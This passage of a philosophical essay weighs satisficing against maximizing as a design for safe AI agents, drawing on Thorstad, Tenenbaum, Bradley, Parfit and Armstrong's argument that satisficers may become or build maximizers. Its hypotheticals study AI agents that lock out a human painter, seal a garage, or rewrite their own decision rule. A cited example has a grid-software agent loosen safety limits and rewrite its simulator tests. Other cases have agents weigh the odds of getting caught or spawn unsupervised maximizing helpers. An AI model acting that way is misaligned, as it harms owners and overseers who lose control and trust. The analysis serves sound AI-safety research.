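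Jon Elster proposed that she should decide at some level to stop deliberating and satisfice there. Thorstad doesn't see how this helps. A satisficer needs an aspiration level, an order for looking at the options and a way to adjust the level, and she can deliberate about each of these. She also can't be sure that acting without further thought will lead to even a satisfactory result. In the house example, a seller who settles on a threshold of 98 without considering that offers cost 2 each will lose money on average.

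Thorstad's own solution is to judge each level separately, always by a maximizing standard. He describes a traveler looking for a hotel room that costs less than $150, is within five miles of a conference, has at least three stars and includes breakfast. She rejects an excellent $100 room because it is six miles away and books a barely satisfactory one at the top of her price range. Thorstad would say that satisficing may have been the best way for her to choose, even though she booked the wrong room. The regress is then harmless, because a person has to answer only the questions she can do something about. For some questions, such as how to think about thinking about thinking, the best answer may be not to deliberate at all.

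If Thorstad is right, designers can have good reason to give a machine a satisficing procedure without having to claim that every order it places is the best one. But the procedure has to be the best available, taking into account the resources it uses, and it is no longer justified once a more thorough search would do better.

### When every option has a better one

Another defense of satisficing would apply even to an agent with unlimited intelligence. Schmidtz borrows an example from the philosopher John Pollock in which an immortal owns a bottle of EverBetter Wine, which improves so quickly that waiting one more day to drink it is always better. No day is the best one, and if he keeps waiting for a better day, he never drinks the wine. Tucker's example of a genie who can grant any level of well-being also has no best option.

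Schmidtz thinks the immortal should pick a day, such as New Year's Eve. The immortal can justify picking some day, because the alternative is to wait forever, even though he can't justify choosing that day over the next one. Even here, Schmidtz explains the choice as the best response to the situation as a whole. Thorstad notes that supporters of maximizing may either make an exception for such cases or keep their standard anyway. If they keep it, no day the immortal could choose meets it.

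A small change to the example gives the immortal a best time to drink. Suppose the wine gains one unit of value a day, but the bottle has a 1 percent chance of breaking each day. The expected value of waiting n days is then n × 0.99ⁿ, which is highest, at about 36.6 units, on days 99 and 100. Real machines also break down and run out of time, so few of them would face a choice with no best option.

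Even if a machine did face a puzzle like Pollock's, it would follow only that the machine has to stop somewhere. The agent in the LessWrong entry that can always make success slightly more probable may stop at a probability of 0.95, but it may also continue to 0.99999999. Pollock's puzzle gives it no reason to prefer the earlier stopping point, and the later one is better by the agent's own measure.

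### Enough singing and enough running

Tenenbaum, in *Acting and satisficing*, looks for a defense that depends neither on limited minds nor on special kinds of value. He argues that other defenses of satisficing face a dilemma. If people may always choose an option simply because it is good enough, a seller may accept $150,000 from a buyer who has offered both $150,000 and $160,000 in writing. Tenenbaum finds this obviously irrational. If people may do so only in special circumstances, such as when holding out for a better offer would make them anxious, a maximizer can agree, because peace of mind also has value. Tenenbaum wants a satisficing rule that is correct for some reason other than maximizing utility.

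His main example is Mary, who wants to run a marathon and also likes to sing. At any moment she would rather sing for another second than go out and train, and one second makes no significant difference to her preparation. But if she chooses to sing every time, she will never be ready, and she would rather run the marathon than do all that singing. There may be no single second at which she went wrong. Tenenbaum concludes that she needs to be judged both at each moment and over the whole period. She may do what she most prefers at each moment, or pass it up in order to train, but over the whole period she has to have trained enough.

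Training at every moment would be no better, because then she would never sing. Her two aims conflict if she pursues either one without limit, so she has to revise them. The simplest revision is to aim for enough of each, given that she is also pursuing the other. Tenenbaum argues that there is no largest amount of singing that still leaves her ready for the race, because another millisecond would never make the difference, or at least she could never know that it did. So however well she can calculate, she has no maximum to aim at, and she succeeds if she does enough of both.

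Mary isn't a radical satisficer in Tucker's sense. Her aims don't rank all the possible combinations of singing and running, so she doesn't refuse an overall result that she ranks higher. She also has a reason to stop singing when she stops to go for a run.

A maximizer could reply that each second of singing does slightly reduce Mary's chance of running the marathon. Suppose a million extra seconds would take her from certainly ready to certainly unready. Each second then reduces her chance by one in a million on average, and she should stop when the pleasure of another second is no longer worth that reduction. But this reply assumes that there is a rate at which she would trade singing for marathons. A decision theorist could try to find one by asking her to choose between many hypothetical combinations, a method that goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey. Tenenbaum accepts that this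 could produce a complete ranking, but he sees no guarantee that her answers would reflect anything significant about her.

He acknowledges a drawback of his position. Mary's preferences are circular, since she prefers each extra second of singing but also prefers running the marathon to the result of all those seconds. Standard decision theory counts this as irrational. Still, his description fits the way people live. Few people who take up running have decided how many minutes of singing a race is worth, and it is hard to see why rationality should require them to.

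### A machine with a vague task

Suppose the people who run the hall ask an AI agent to keep the building in decent condition for years without spending too much. The task is long and its aims, like Mary's, are vague. Whether the agent is in her situation depends on how its designers turned the request into a goal.

If they gave the agent a utility function, they also gave it an exact exchange rate between repairs and money, so its goal is precise even though the request was vague. It can rank any two maintenance plans, even if it can't find the best one, so Tenenbaum's argument doesn't apply to it. An agent without a utility function, working only from the written request, may be closer to Mary. If nothing in its aims settles how much a repair is worth, it couldn't find the best amount of maintenance even with unlimited computing power, and doing enough would be the right standard. This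 would change if training had given the agent a precise measure of success that its designers didn't know about.

But vagueness alone wouldn't restrain the agent. Mary trains in moderation because she also wants to sing. Tenenbaum says a person with no other aim in life would train as much as she could without risking injury. An agent that cared only about the condition of the hall would likewise have no reason to hold back on repairs. A budget gives it a second aim, but it may still not care about the neighbors or other people who need the same builders. And "enough" sets only a minimum for each aim, so it permits extreme means, just as an expected-utility satisficer's threshold does.

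Slote argues only that people may take less than they could, whereas Tenenbaum claims that in situations like Mary's it is impossible to maximize. To turn itself into a maximizer, the maintenance agent would first have to choose a utility function, and any function would settle trade-offs that its present aims leave open. It would then be replacing its aims with more precise ones, which it might have reason to avoid. But like the expected-utility satisficer, it could still hand the work to a maximizer that it expected to do well enough.

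## An agent told to paint one car pink: when stopping short is needless loss

Unlike the maintenance agent's job, which is vague and never finished, painting one car pink is a precise job with an obvious end. Yudkowsky's pink car example, from the LessWrong entry on mild optimization, shows why it still isn't easy to build an agent that does the job and then stops.

### A job with no last step

Suppose the agent's utility is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise, which makes it a very simple bounded-utility maximizer. Like the capped chair buyer, it will keep raising the probability of success. The paint might peel, or its camera might be faulty, so it prefers a plan that succeeds with probability 0.9999 to one that succeeds with probability 0.999.

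Suppose each hour of painting and checking removes nine tenths of the remaining chance of failure. The agent's probability of success is then 0.9 after one hour, 0.99 after two, 0.999 after three and 0.9999 after four. The fourth hour adds only 0.0009 and the fifth 0.00009, but the agent's utility function has no penalty for working another hour. According to the LessWrong entry, such an agent would even turn all reachable matter into pink cars if that slightly raised the probability that at least one car was pink.

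*Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, explains how he makes the same point with paperclips. An agent that wants exactly ten paperclips and seems to have made them still gains more by checking the count than by doing nothing.

### A three percent chance of anything

*Other-izing*, an entry on Arbital, a website about mathematics and AI safety, considers an expected-utility satisficer that approves any policy with an expected utility of at least 0.95. This agent may stop after two hours, because doing so has an expected utility of 0.99, which is above its threshold.

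It may also do something stranger. Suppose policy X has an expected utility of 0.98 and policy Y has an expected utility of 0. The agent could choose between them at random, taking Y with probability q. The expected utility of doing so is

0.98 × (1 − q)

which is at least 0.95 as long as q is no greater than 1 − 0.95/0.98, or about 0.0306. So the agent may follow a useless policy up to about 3.06 percent of the time. Arbital calls this giving away a needlessly large amount of utility, and the entry's verdict is that people would be disturbed to find an otherwise well-designed AI doing it.

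Simon's house seller took a lower price because he had not yet seen the better offers. The painting agent has already found X and could follow it every time, so mixing in Y saves no effort and gives it no new information. Philosophers call this gratuitous suboptimality, or needless loss, and Tucker calls the same complaint the Insufficient Reason Objection. The agent is harder to defend than Slote's worker, who doesn't need a snack, because the car's owner does want the car painted and the agent has no wants that 0.95 would satisfy.

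Policy Y could be harmful, because the utility function gives 0 to every outcome without a pink car. Y could mean leaving the car alone, painting it green or burning down the garage. A more capable agent can follow Y more often and still meet the threshold. If its best policy succeeds with a probability of 0.99999999, it can follow Y almost 5 percent of the time. Designers can reduce this by raising the threshold. If X succeeds with a probability of 0.98 and the threshold is 0.979, the agent could follow Y only about 0.1 percent of the time, but it would then be close to a maximizer.

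The rule doesn't force the agent to waste anything, and an actual satisficer might well follow X every time. But then something other than the threshold would be making it choose X, and the designers would need to know what.

### Preventing something better

The same gap in the rule allows behavior that is worse than wasteful. In *Against Satisficing Consequentialism*, Bradley (2006) criticizes a similar rule in ethics. Satisficing consequentialism permits an act if its outcome is good enough, and some people favor it because they think morality would demand too much if it always required the best. Bradley formulates several versions of the theory and argues that each permits people to bring about a worse outcome in order to prevent a better one.

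The painting agent could also act to prevent a better result. Suppose a professional is already working on the car and has a 0.98 probability of finishing the job if the agent does nothing. The agent locks her out and paints the car itself, with a 0.95 probability of success. Its rule allows this because 0.95 meets its threshold. Saving effort can't justify the choice, since the agent worked to prevent the better result. The agent is more like someone who throws the candy bars away than like Slote's worker, who only leaves them in the refrigerator.

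Some defenders of the theory have tried to exclude such cases by allowing people to do less than the best only when doing the best would require a personal sacrifice. Bradley argues that these attempts also fail. Personal sacrifice would hardly apply to a machine anyway, since the agent sacrifices nothing by letting the professional finish unless its designers have told it to count something as a sacrifice.

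Bradley asks which acts are right, not what anyone will do. Most people who accept satisficing would never lock the painter out, because they are considerate, or busy, or wouldn't think of it. Nothing like this would stop an AI agent unless its designers or its training put it there.

### Choosing among the acceptable plans

An obvious repair is to give the agent a second criterion for choosing among the plans that reach its threshold. If that criterion is expected utility, the agent is a maximizer again. Designers worried about side effects might prefer low impact as the criterion, so the agent takes the acceptable plan that changes the rest of the world least.

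This doesn't get rid of the coin toss. Suppose X has an impact of 10 and doing nothing has an impact of 0. If the agent follows X with a probability of 0.95/0.98 and otherwise does nothing, its expected impact falls to about 9.7. It can dilute any plan above the threshold this way until the plan just reaches 0.95, and the expected impact always falls. The agent now has a reason to give up the extra 0.03, so the loss is no longer needless but a case of motivated submaximization.

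But such an agent satisfices only with respect to the car. It still minimizes impact, and so may exploit any flaw in the impact measure. Suppose designers therefore set a second threshold and accept any impact up to 12. The agent may then mix X with painting the car green, if that also has an impact of 12 or less, even though this gains nothing on either measure. Needless loss returns when both criteria have thresholds and nothing else decides between the plans that meet them.

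Another repair is to limit the agent's resources, such as time, and have it choose the best plan within that limit. An agent allowed three hours would reach 0.999 and stop. It wouldn't mix X with a useless policy, because X alone scores higher, and it wouldn't replace the professional's 0.98 with its own 0.95. Designers could get the same result by subtracting a penalty for time from the agent's score. With a penalty of 0.005 per hour, the agent would use the third hour, which adds 0.009, but not the fourth.

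Both agents avoid the waste by maximizing. The first takes the highest-scoring plan on a shorter list, and the second has a utility function that counts time spent as a loss. Neither has a probability of a pink car that it treats as good enough. The limit on hours is a fact about the problem, like the steel supply in Simon's factory. Making the agent pass over the top plan on its list would also gain little, because in many steps of reasoning, according to the LessWrong entry, taking the highest-ranking solution would be just as easy as taking a high-ranking one at random.

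Low effort doesn't guarantee safety either. According to the entry, an agent that isn't trying very hard could still find an undemanding plan that ends with galaxies of pink cars. For example, it could spend a few minutes building a maximizer to do the job.

Arbital also describes a meliorizer, an agent that replaces its current policy only with one that has a higher expected utility. If it already follows X, it will refuse the coin toss and leave the professional alone unless it can do better than she can. But nothing in its rule prevents a move from 0.999 to 0.9999, so the rule sets no stopping point. Arbital lists finding a better rule than maximizing, satisficing or meliorizing as an open problem. The rule would have to suit an agent that can't compute the expected utility of every possible action, and ideally it would be reflectively stable.

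### When a lower score is a better result

A defender of the satisficer could reply that all these losses are losses on a proxy. The owner wanted a pink car, an intact garage and good relations with her neighbors, not a probability of 0.9999 regardless of the side effects. The table uses invented values, with the agent's proxy in the first column of numbers and each result's real value to the owner in the second.

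| Plan | Probability that the car is pink | Value to the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the car alone | 0 | 0 |
| Apply one coat | 0.96 | 80 |
| Apply two coats and inspect them | 0.98 | 90 |
| Apply ten coats, seal the garage and keep everyone out for good | 0.9999 | −500 |

A maximizer takes the last plan, which is by far the worst for the owner. An agent that settled for two coats would score 0.0199 lower on the proxy, and the owner would be 590 better off.

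The reply doesn't justify every loss. If the agent mixes the two-coat plan with leaving the car alone to score exactly 0.95, the value to the owner falls from 90 to about 87. She loses because the proxy and her real wishes agree about these two plans. Mixing doesn't make the last plan safe either, since its value to her is still about −475 when it is mixed in the same way to score 0.95. Giving up some of the proxy score helps her only when doing so avoids a plan that the proxy overrates.

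The threshold does not make the agent give up the right part, because all three painting plans score above 0.95. If the agent chose among them with equal probability, the owner's expected value would be −110, so she would be better off without the agent. A search satisficer that considered simple plans first would apply one coat and stop, but only the order of its search would protect her.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar railway example. An agent controls two switches at a junction where two trains are approaching. People value the result at 0.9 if both trains go straight on, at 0.7 or 0.4 if only one turns, depending on which, and at 0 if both turn and crash. The agent's proxy matches these values except that it gives the crash a value of 1, so a strong enough optimizer will crash the trains. A satisficer with a threshold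 of 0.9 might send both trains straight on, or it might crash them.

Cross and colleagues then ask how accurate a proxy must be to rule out such a result. They prove that in a finite world where people regard no state as perfect, designers can exclude every catastrophic proxy only by requiring the proxy to be right about every state. Designers can tolerate more errors if people regard several states as perfect. The theorem concerns the worst proxy that could pass the designers' test and doesn't establish how often training would produce one. Cross and colleagues take their results as a reason to build agents that optimize less hard.

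### How much a proxy would have to contain

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives conditions under which nearly any proxy would lead a sufficiently capable maximizer to catastrophe. In its model, designers have a true reward function that scores outcomes. Before the agent learns about its environment, they give it a fixed proxy that contains some information about the true function. The proxy is consequentialist, which here means that it scores outcomes and ignores the actions that led to them. The agent then learns how its environment works and follows the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

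One of their illustrations is a coding agent that maintains the software of an energy grid. Its proxy measures the number of power outages and whether the code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. So the agent loosens the limits and rewrites the simulator so that the code still passes, which puts the grid at serious risk of a blackout. Designers could forbid both tricks once they knew about them, but they couldn't list every such trick in advance.

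Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe using two baselines. The higher one is the best performance an agent could achieve with a policy chosen without any information about the environment or the designers' wishes. For example, a humanoid robot run by an untrained neural network would probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The lower baseline is what a highly capable agent would achieve by maximizing a reward function unrelated to what the designers want, reorganizing the world for an arbitrary purpose. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold somewhere between the two. In this model, an incompetent agent is therefore fairly safe, and the danger comes from capable agents that pursue the wrong goal.

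Their main theorem sets a minimum for the number of bits of information about the true reward that a proxy must contain if maximizing it is to be safe:

I ≥ D/p

Here p is the highest average probability with which a capable agent could bring about any one outcome. D measures how far the safety threshold lies above the lower baseline, after an allowance for variation. Roughly, D grows with the information needed to identify one safe outcome, and 1/p is the number of safe outcomes that designers would have to identify before the agent could expect to attain one. Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that designers might need to specify millions or billions of outcomes.

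How hard the minimum is to meet depends on the numbers. Suppose the safety threshold is 0.5, the lower baseline with its allowance is 0.001, and p is one in a million. D is then about 4 bits, so the proxy must contain at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. Designers could easily supply that much, so the theorem would not rule out a safe proxy. It rules one out in practice only if safe outcomes are far rarer than in this example or particular outcomes are far harder to attain. Marklund and colleagues argue that complex environments meet these conditions, but they don't estimate the quantities for a real system.

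The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learned one burned garage was bad would learn nothing about the next. I'd most like to see this assumption relaxed, since people train reward models on examples so that the models will generalize to new cases. A second theorem assumes that the agent generalizes perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not at all between groups. Marklund and colleagues argue that the minimum could still be very high, though their calculation covers only deterministic environments where the outcomes within a group are equally attainable. They leave for later work both more realistic kinds of generalization and systems that developers train for a limited time and then freeze, which don't explicitly maximize anything once in use.

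A third theorem, Goldilocks' Law, concerns an agent that is penalized for departing from the best uninformed policies. However little information the designers can convey, this agent does better than the higher baseline with some proxy and some strength of optimization. The only condition is that some of those uninformed policies may turn out better than others. But the theorem proves only that such a combination exists. Designers who already have a proxy can't use the theorem to find the right strength, or even to learn whether any strength would make their proxy useful.

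The restrained agent in this theorem has no threshold. It maximizes its proxy reward minus the penalty, which keeps it close to behavior that was harmless to begin with. An expected-utility satisficer with the same proxy could still follow the unrestrained maximizer's policy. So the theorems, on the stated assumptions, give designers a reason to be wary of maximizing a fixed proxy, but not a reason to use a threshold instead. Marklund and colleagues also propose that designers keep correcting the proxy while the agent works, which might reduce the risk without limiting what the agent can do.

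### Making an agent irrational for good reason

The car's owner has an excellent reason to want the agent to pass up the plan that scores 0.9999. The agent doesn't have that reason, because its utility function includes pink cars but not garages or neighbors. When it settles for two coats, the 0.0199 it gives up is a needless loss by its own measure, though its designers have good reason to accept it. When the agent tosses a coin between two coats and no paint, the loss is needless for the owner and designers too.

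Designers could try to give the agent their reason by making it uncertain whether its proxy is right, so that it has something to weigh against a suspiciously high score. But if the agent chose the best option given that uncertainty, it would be maximizing its estimate of what the designers want.

If the agent can't share the reason, its designers are deliberately building something that chooses badly by its own standard. Parfit (1984) argued in *Reasons and Persons* that a rational person may do this to himself. A robber breaks into a man's house and threatens to shoot his children one by one unless he opens the safe. The man expects the robber will probably kill them all either way, so he takes a drug that makes him briefly but thoroughly irrational. He tells the robber that he loves his children, and that the robber should therefore go ahead and kill them. Since threats no longer work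 on him, the robber can only flee. Parfit concludes that taking the drug was rational, although what the man does under its influence is irrational.

David Gauthier disagreed about the second part. He held that if a disposition is good for a person to have, then it is rational to act on it. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, replies with a version of the case in which the robber sees the man take the drug and knows what it does. The man's crazy acts now achieve nothing, since the robber is already convinced. If the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them, Gauthier has to call that rational, which Parfit finds hard to believe.

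Parfit's cases are about people who change themselves, but the argument seems to carry over to changing someone or something else. If the man's brother were the only person who knew the combination of the safe, the man would have much the same reason to give his brother the drug (leaving aside whether he had any right to), because the benefit comes from the disposition, whoever has it. So designers can have good reason to build a satisficer even if Pettit was right that satisficing is irrational.

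Designers do need to check what else satisficing makes an agent do. The man in the story accepts that he might hurt himself or his children while the drug has him out of his mind, because he has no gun and the risk is small. If a second drug made him ignore threats but left him otherwise sensible, he should take that one. Likewise, designers who want an agent that passes up extreme plans have no reason to accept one that also tosses coins or locks out the painter, if they can build one that does neither.

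The comparison fails in one important respect. The man wants his children to live, and his madness helps to save them, so it would be irrational by his own standards to recover while the robber is in the house. But the painting agent's threshold protects the owner's garage, which the agent does not value.

Another of Parfit's cases is closer. Two people live on a desert island, and each can see what the other intends. One tries to enslave the other by threatening to set off a bomb, so the other makes himself into someone who ignores threats. This keeps him free until the first, in a careless moment, threatens to blow them both up unless he is given a coconut. A rescue party has just landed, so if the threat-ignorer handed over the coconut, he would soon be free. His disposition was worth having, but it would now be rational for him to get rid of it if he could. By contrast, the painting agent's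 threshold was never worth having, as measured by the agent's own utility function.

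## An agent content with nine paperclips: becoming or building a maximizer

The painting agent gains nothing, by its own measure, from having a threshold. If it could rewrite its code, it might therefore remove the threshold, and the owner would lose whatever protection the threshold gave her garage. Stuart Armstrong argued that designers should expect something like this in a short LessWrong post from October 2011, *Satisficers want to become maximisers*. Writers on AI safety still cite it, most recently in a February 2026 post about how AI models could acquire open-ended goals.

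### The easiest way to nine

Armstrong's agent values every paperclip equally and accepts any plan with an expected total of at least nine. Once it is 90 percent sure that it has made ten paperclips, its expected total is 0.9 × 10 = 9, which meets the threshold. Armstrong saw the appeal of an agent that can stop there, despite the remaining 10 percent of doubt. An ordinary maximizer would keep making paperclips, and a maximizer with a capped utility function would keep counting the ones it had.

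His argument against relying on it starts from an inequality:

E(U, with a maximizer of U at work) ≥ E(U, with a satisficer of U at work)

U is the number of paperclips and E stands for expected value. If the two agents differ only in their decision rules, the maximizer's choice is always at least as good as the satisficer's, because it takes the option with the highest expected number of paperclips. Armstrong allows one exception, for worlds where other agents punish maximizers for being maximizers. A commenter objected that a satisficer might do better by being more cautious. Armstrong replied that its caution is what makes it worse at raising expected utility, which is all the inequality measures.

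Suppose the satisficer has found a plan, S, that produces nine paperclips. It could carry out S itself, or it could turn itself into a maximizer and let the maximizer carry out S. If S is complicated and the agent can change its decision rule with a small edit, becoming a maximizer is the easier way to get nine paperclips. Armstrong concludes that unless designers write exceedingly good rules against this, they should assume that satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximizers.

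The inequality shows only that the agent may convert, because converting will reach nine paperclips whenever staying a satisficer would. The post's title makes the stronger claim that the agent wants to convert. That depends on converting being easier, but an expected-utility satisficer accepts any plan that is good enough, whether easy or hard. Ease would matter if the agent looked at easy plans first and took the first acceptable one, as a search satisficer might, or if its designers had also given it the goal of saving effort.

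### Sally at the game show

A commenter called BruceyB supplied a case in which the agent does have a reason to convert. Sally the Satisficer, whose threshold is nine expected paperclips, appears on a game show that opens with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she turns those down, she gets ten. Before the toss, she compares her prospects:

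Staying a satisficer: ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5

Becoming a maximizer: ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9

As a satisficer, Sally would take the nine paperclips because nine is enough. Only a maximizer would hold out for ten, so she rewrites herself as a maximizer.

Her rule would also let her refuse the nine, since ten is enough too, but that helps her only if she is certain to refuse. A lost toss brings eight, so she needs ten from a won toss to average nine. If she refuses with probability r, her expected total is 8.5 + r/2, which reaches nine only when r is 1. She falls short because she applies the same threshold again after winning, when nine looks sufficient, and so gives up the extra paperclip she was counting on to make up for a loss.

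BruceyB calls the example contrived. Nine is the most that anyone can expect from this game, so Sally can meet her threshold only by playing as a maximizer would. If the loser's prize were nine paperclips, she could average nine without changing. She also doesn't have to become a maximizer, because a satisficer with a threshold of ten would turn down the first offer just as reliably.

She could also avoid rewriting herself by choosing a whole strategy before the toss and sticking to it. Refusing the first offer has an expected total of 9 and accepting it has 8.5, so she chooses to refuse under her rule, and she does so even though nine paperclips would by then seem enough. Commenters connected this with updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy that looked best before it received its latest information. Armstrong added to his post that such a satisficer would already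 behave as a maximizer in many situations, and that it might still turn itself into one as a precaution if it couldn't work out every strategy in advance. Another commenter pointed out that it would not be quite the same as a maximizer. If the loser's prize were nine, accepting the first offer would average 9 and refusing it 9.5, so a maximizer would refuse, but a satisficer that chose whole strategies could do either.

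The example also helps explain a disagreement about terms. Arbital describes satisficing as reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable. In *Not all non maximisers become maximisers* (2017), Armstrong denies that it is even consistent, because a satisficer will sometimes prefer to become a maximizer. Arbital and Armstrong seem to have different agents in mind. Before the coin toss, a satisficer that applies its threshold separately to each choice would not approve of a successor like itself. A satisficer that judges whole policies could approve of a successor that will follow an acceptable policy. But neither satisficer would reject a maximizer as a successor, so neither is reflectively stable.

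Recent work on such questions also relies on choosing policies in advance. Earlier researchers had studied agents that must prove that their actions meet some criterion, and they ran into Löb's theorem, which limits what a formal system can prove about the reliability of its own proofs. Such an agent has trouble trusting a successor that reasons as it does. As Demski and colleagues recount, Armstrong observed that agents that reason with probabilities avoid this problem, though he didn't prove that they would preserve their own design. The results that Demski and colleagues sketch for maximizers rely on versions of updateless decision theory. Planning ahead would remove Sally's inconsistency, but it would give her no reason to object to a maximizing successor.

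### An agent that already has enough

Sally converts because she would otherwise fall short. One commenter asked why an agent already above its threshold wouldn't stay a satisficer. Armstrong replied that converting would certainly meet the threshold, whereas staying a satisficer might not. He added that if staying always met the threshold, the agent would be content to remain a satisficer forever and never get anything done.

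This reply is good for an agent that hasn't made any paperclips or settled on a way to make them, because that agent has to do something. But it doesn't have to become a maximizer. If an ordinary machine has a 0.95 probability of producing ten paperclips, the expected total is 9.5, and the agent can run the machine and stop. The worry about endless idleness also seems misplaced for an agent that correctly predicts its own behavior. If it expected to do nothing, it would expect no paperclips and would not be content.

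Another commenter suggested that a satisficer would want to stay satisfied, so it would prefer a guaranteed 20 paperclips to a 90 percent chance of an astronomical number, and would avoid becoming a maximizer that takes such gambles. Armstrong answered that his satisficer is motivated only to take an action that meets the threshold, not to keep meeting it afterwards. He had tried to design one that would keep meeting it but couldn't get it to work.

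Suppose the agent must never let its expected total fall below nine paperclips, and it is 90 percent sure that a closed box contains ten. If it opens the box, there is a 10 percent chance that it will find nothing and its expected total will drop to zero. It can avoid that risk by not looking. Armstrong predicted that an agent with this requirement would blind itself or turn itself off as soon as it reached the threshold, to keep out new information.

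*The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that developers should keep an AI's unintended preferences satisfied when doing so takes few resources, because these preferences become dangerous when the AI's best way to satisfy them is to get around its developers' control. The post compares them to hunger, which doesn't stop someone from being a good person while there is enough to eat. Applied to Armstrong's agent, this would remove the kind of reason that Sally had, since an agent with plenty of paperclips doesn't need a maximizer to get more. But the maximizer would also leave it with plenty, so it has no need to refuse one.

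### Capping the average or capping the outcome

Armstrong's agent is satisfied by an average, and averages can be satisfied in odd ways. A commenter contrasted two formulas:

min(E(paperclips), 9)

E(min(paperclips, 9))

The first formula calculates the average and then caps it, as Armstrong's agent in effect does. The second caps every outcome before averaging, as a bounded-utility maximizer does. The table applies both formulas to some of the gambles commenters discussed, using 10¹⁰¹ to represent an astronomical number.

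| Option | Expected paperclips | Average capped at 9 | Each outcome capped at 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 for certain | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 20 for certain | 20 | 9 | 9 |
| 10¹⁰¹ with probability 0.9, otherwise none | 9 × 10¹⁰⁰ | 9 | 8.1 |
| 10¹⁰¹ with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰, otherwise none | 10 | 9 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁰⁰ |

Armstrong's agent finds all four options acceptable. It could take the last one and stop, content, even though it would almost certainly never have a paperclip. This counts against the appealing idea that the agent would make about ten paperclips and then stop, because it only needs a high enough average, however that comes about.

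An agent that caps each outcome would refuse both gambles. Unlike Armstrong's agent, it would also have a reason of its own not to hand its work to a maximizer of uncapped paperclips. Offered the second and third options, that maximizer would choose the gamble, which is worth 8.1 to the capped agent, over the 20 certain paperclips, which are worth 9. But the capped agent has this reason because it is already a maximizer with a different utility function. It would willingly build a more capable maximizer of capped paperclips, which could keep checking the count indefinitely.

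Several commenters thought that by "satisficer" people really mean the capped agent. Armstrong replied that the disagreement was about the definition of the word. Satisficers tend to become maximizers under his definition and already are maximizers under the commenters' definition.

### Penalties and hired help

Converting could be risky. One commenter observed that an agent that tried to take over the world would provoke opposition and might be defeated, so a satisficer might prefer to make modest demands that people were likely to grant. This widens Armstrong's exception about punishment. How well the risk restrains the agent depends on the chance of being caught and the number of paperclips it can expect either way. Suppose the agent can expect 9.5 paperclips if it stays as it is and 10 if it converts undetected, but gets none if people catch it converting. With an 8 percent chance of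 being caught, converting is worth 0.92 × 10 = 9.2 paperclips. An agent that wanted as many paperclips as possible would stay as it was, because 9.5 is more than 9.2. The satisficer accepts either, because both are above nine. Its threshold makes it harder to deter than the first agent, since its rule forbids converting only when the chance of being caught exceeds 10 percent.

Designers could instead block the agent from editing its own code, but it might then build a maximizer as a separate machine. A commenter who had written about the problem in 2009 thought this was the more serious danger. Building a helper that gathers resources without limit is often a simple way to reach a goal, and the helper may carry on unsupervised after its maker is satisfied. Another commenter said that a self-replicating paperclip factory would be nowhere near a maximizer but still extremely dangerous. Arbital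 adds that a satisficer may create parts inside its own mind that don't satisfice. For instance, it could keep its threshold for the final decision but leave the planning to a search routine that looks for the highest score it can find.

The same argument appears in *Can we just make it lazy?*, from the online companion to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Its first example is a very lazy person who sees an easy way to create a harder-working mind and give it all the work. She has a reason to do so because she hates effort. An AI that doesn't mind effort much, and that does what is needed and then stops, has less reason to build the harder worker. But it would probably find building one just as easy, and it would have no qualms about doing so.

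A longer companion page, *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, considers whether developers could train the problem away, for example by penalizing an AI whenever it did more than a task needed. It predicts that this would produce "something like a surface patch" that would not survive as the AI grew more capable and modified itself. It argues that pushing the world in some direction is a simpler and more stable plan than pushing a little, not too hard, and never building anything that pushes harder. The page presents this as a lesson from past research and doesn't report an experiment that tests it. But the conditions in the second plan do show that a restrained agent would need much more than a threshold.

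An agent with several goals might seem safer, because a successor that maximized one of them could ruin the others. If Armstrong's agent also wanted nine expected staples, it would have to reject a successor that turned all the available wire into paperclips. Armstrong replied that designers can fold two thresholds, N₁ and N₂, into one by requiring

E(min(U₁ − N₁, U₂ − N₂)) > 0

This condition is stricter than two separate thresholds because it counts only the worse of the two results in each outcome. A plan with equal chances of 20 paperclips and no staples or 20 staples and no paperclips averages ten of each, so it meets both separate thresholds but fails the combined condition. His main point still holds, since a successor that maximizes the combined quantity will be acceptable whenever any successor is. The commenter who pressed the objection thought an agent with hundreds of goals would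 find it hard to neglect everything else people care about. That may be so, but the protection would then come from the long list of goals, and a maximizer with the same list would provide it too.

### From permission to instability

Armstrong located the source of the trouble more exactly in *Agents that don't become maximisers* (2017). He describes a satisficer by a step function g, which is 0 when expected utility is below the threshold and 1 when it is at or above it. A maximizer picks plan p over plan q if

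E(U given p) > E(U given q)

Since g never goes down as expected utility goes up, it follows that

g(E(U given p)) ≥ g(E(U given q))

So whatever the maximizer picks is also permissible for the satisficer. The reverse isn't true, because plan q may reach the threshold and still be a plan that no maximizer would choose. Armstrong puts the instability down to this change from > to ≥. (An agent with an upper limit on expected utility as well as a lower one would have to refuse some maximizers.)

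An agent can therefore be open to conversion without wanting it. Sally has a reason to convert because staying as she is would leave her short, and the lazy person has one because she wants to save effort. An agent that is above its threshold and has no other aims has no reason for or against converting. Whether it converts will depend on how it happens to choose among acceptable plans.

Even if a satisficer merely lacks a reason to refuse becoming a maximizer, that may be a problem for designers, because a maximizer will not ordinarily turn itself back into a satisficer. Suppose a satisficer revises its own code 300 times, with a 1 percent chance each time of picking a maximizing version. The probability that it is still a satisficer after all 300 revisions is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. The 1 percent is only an illustration, and an agent with a settled habit of leaving its decision rule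 alone might never convert. But the habit would then be preserving the threshold, and the designers would have to know that the habit would last.

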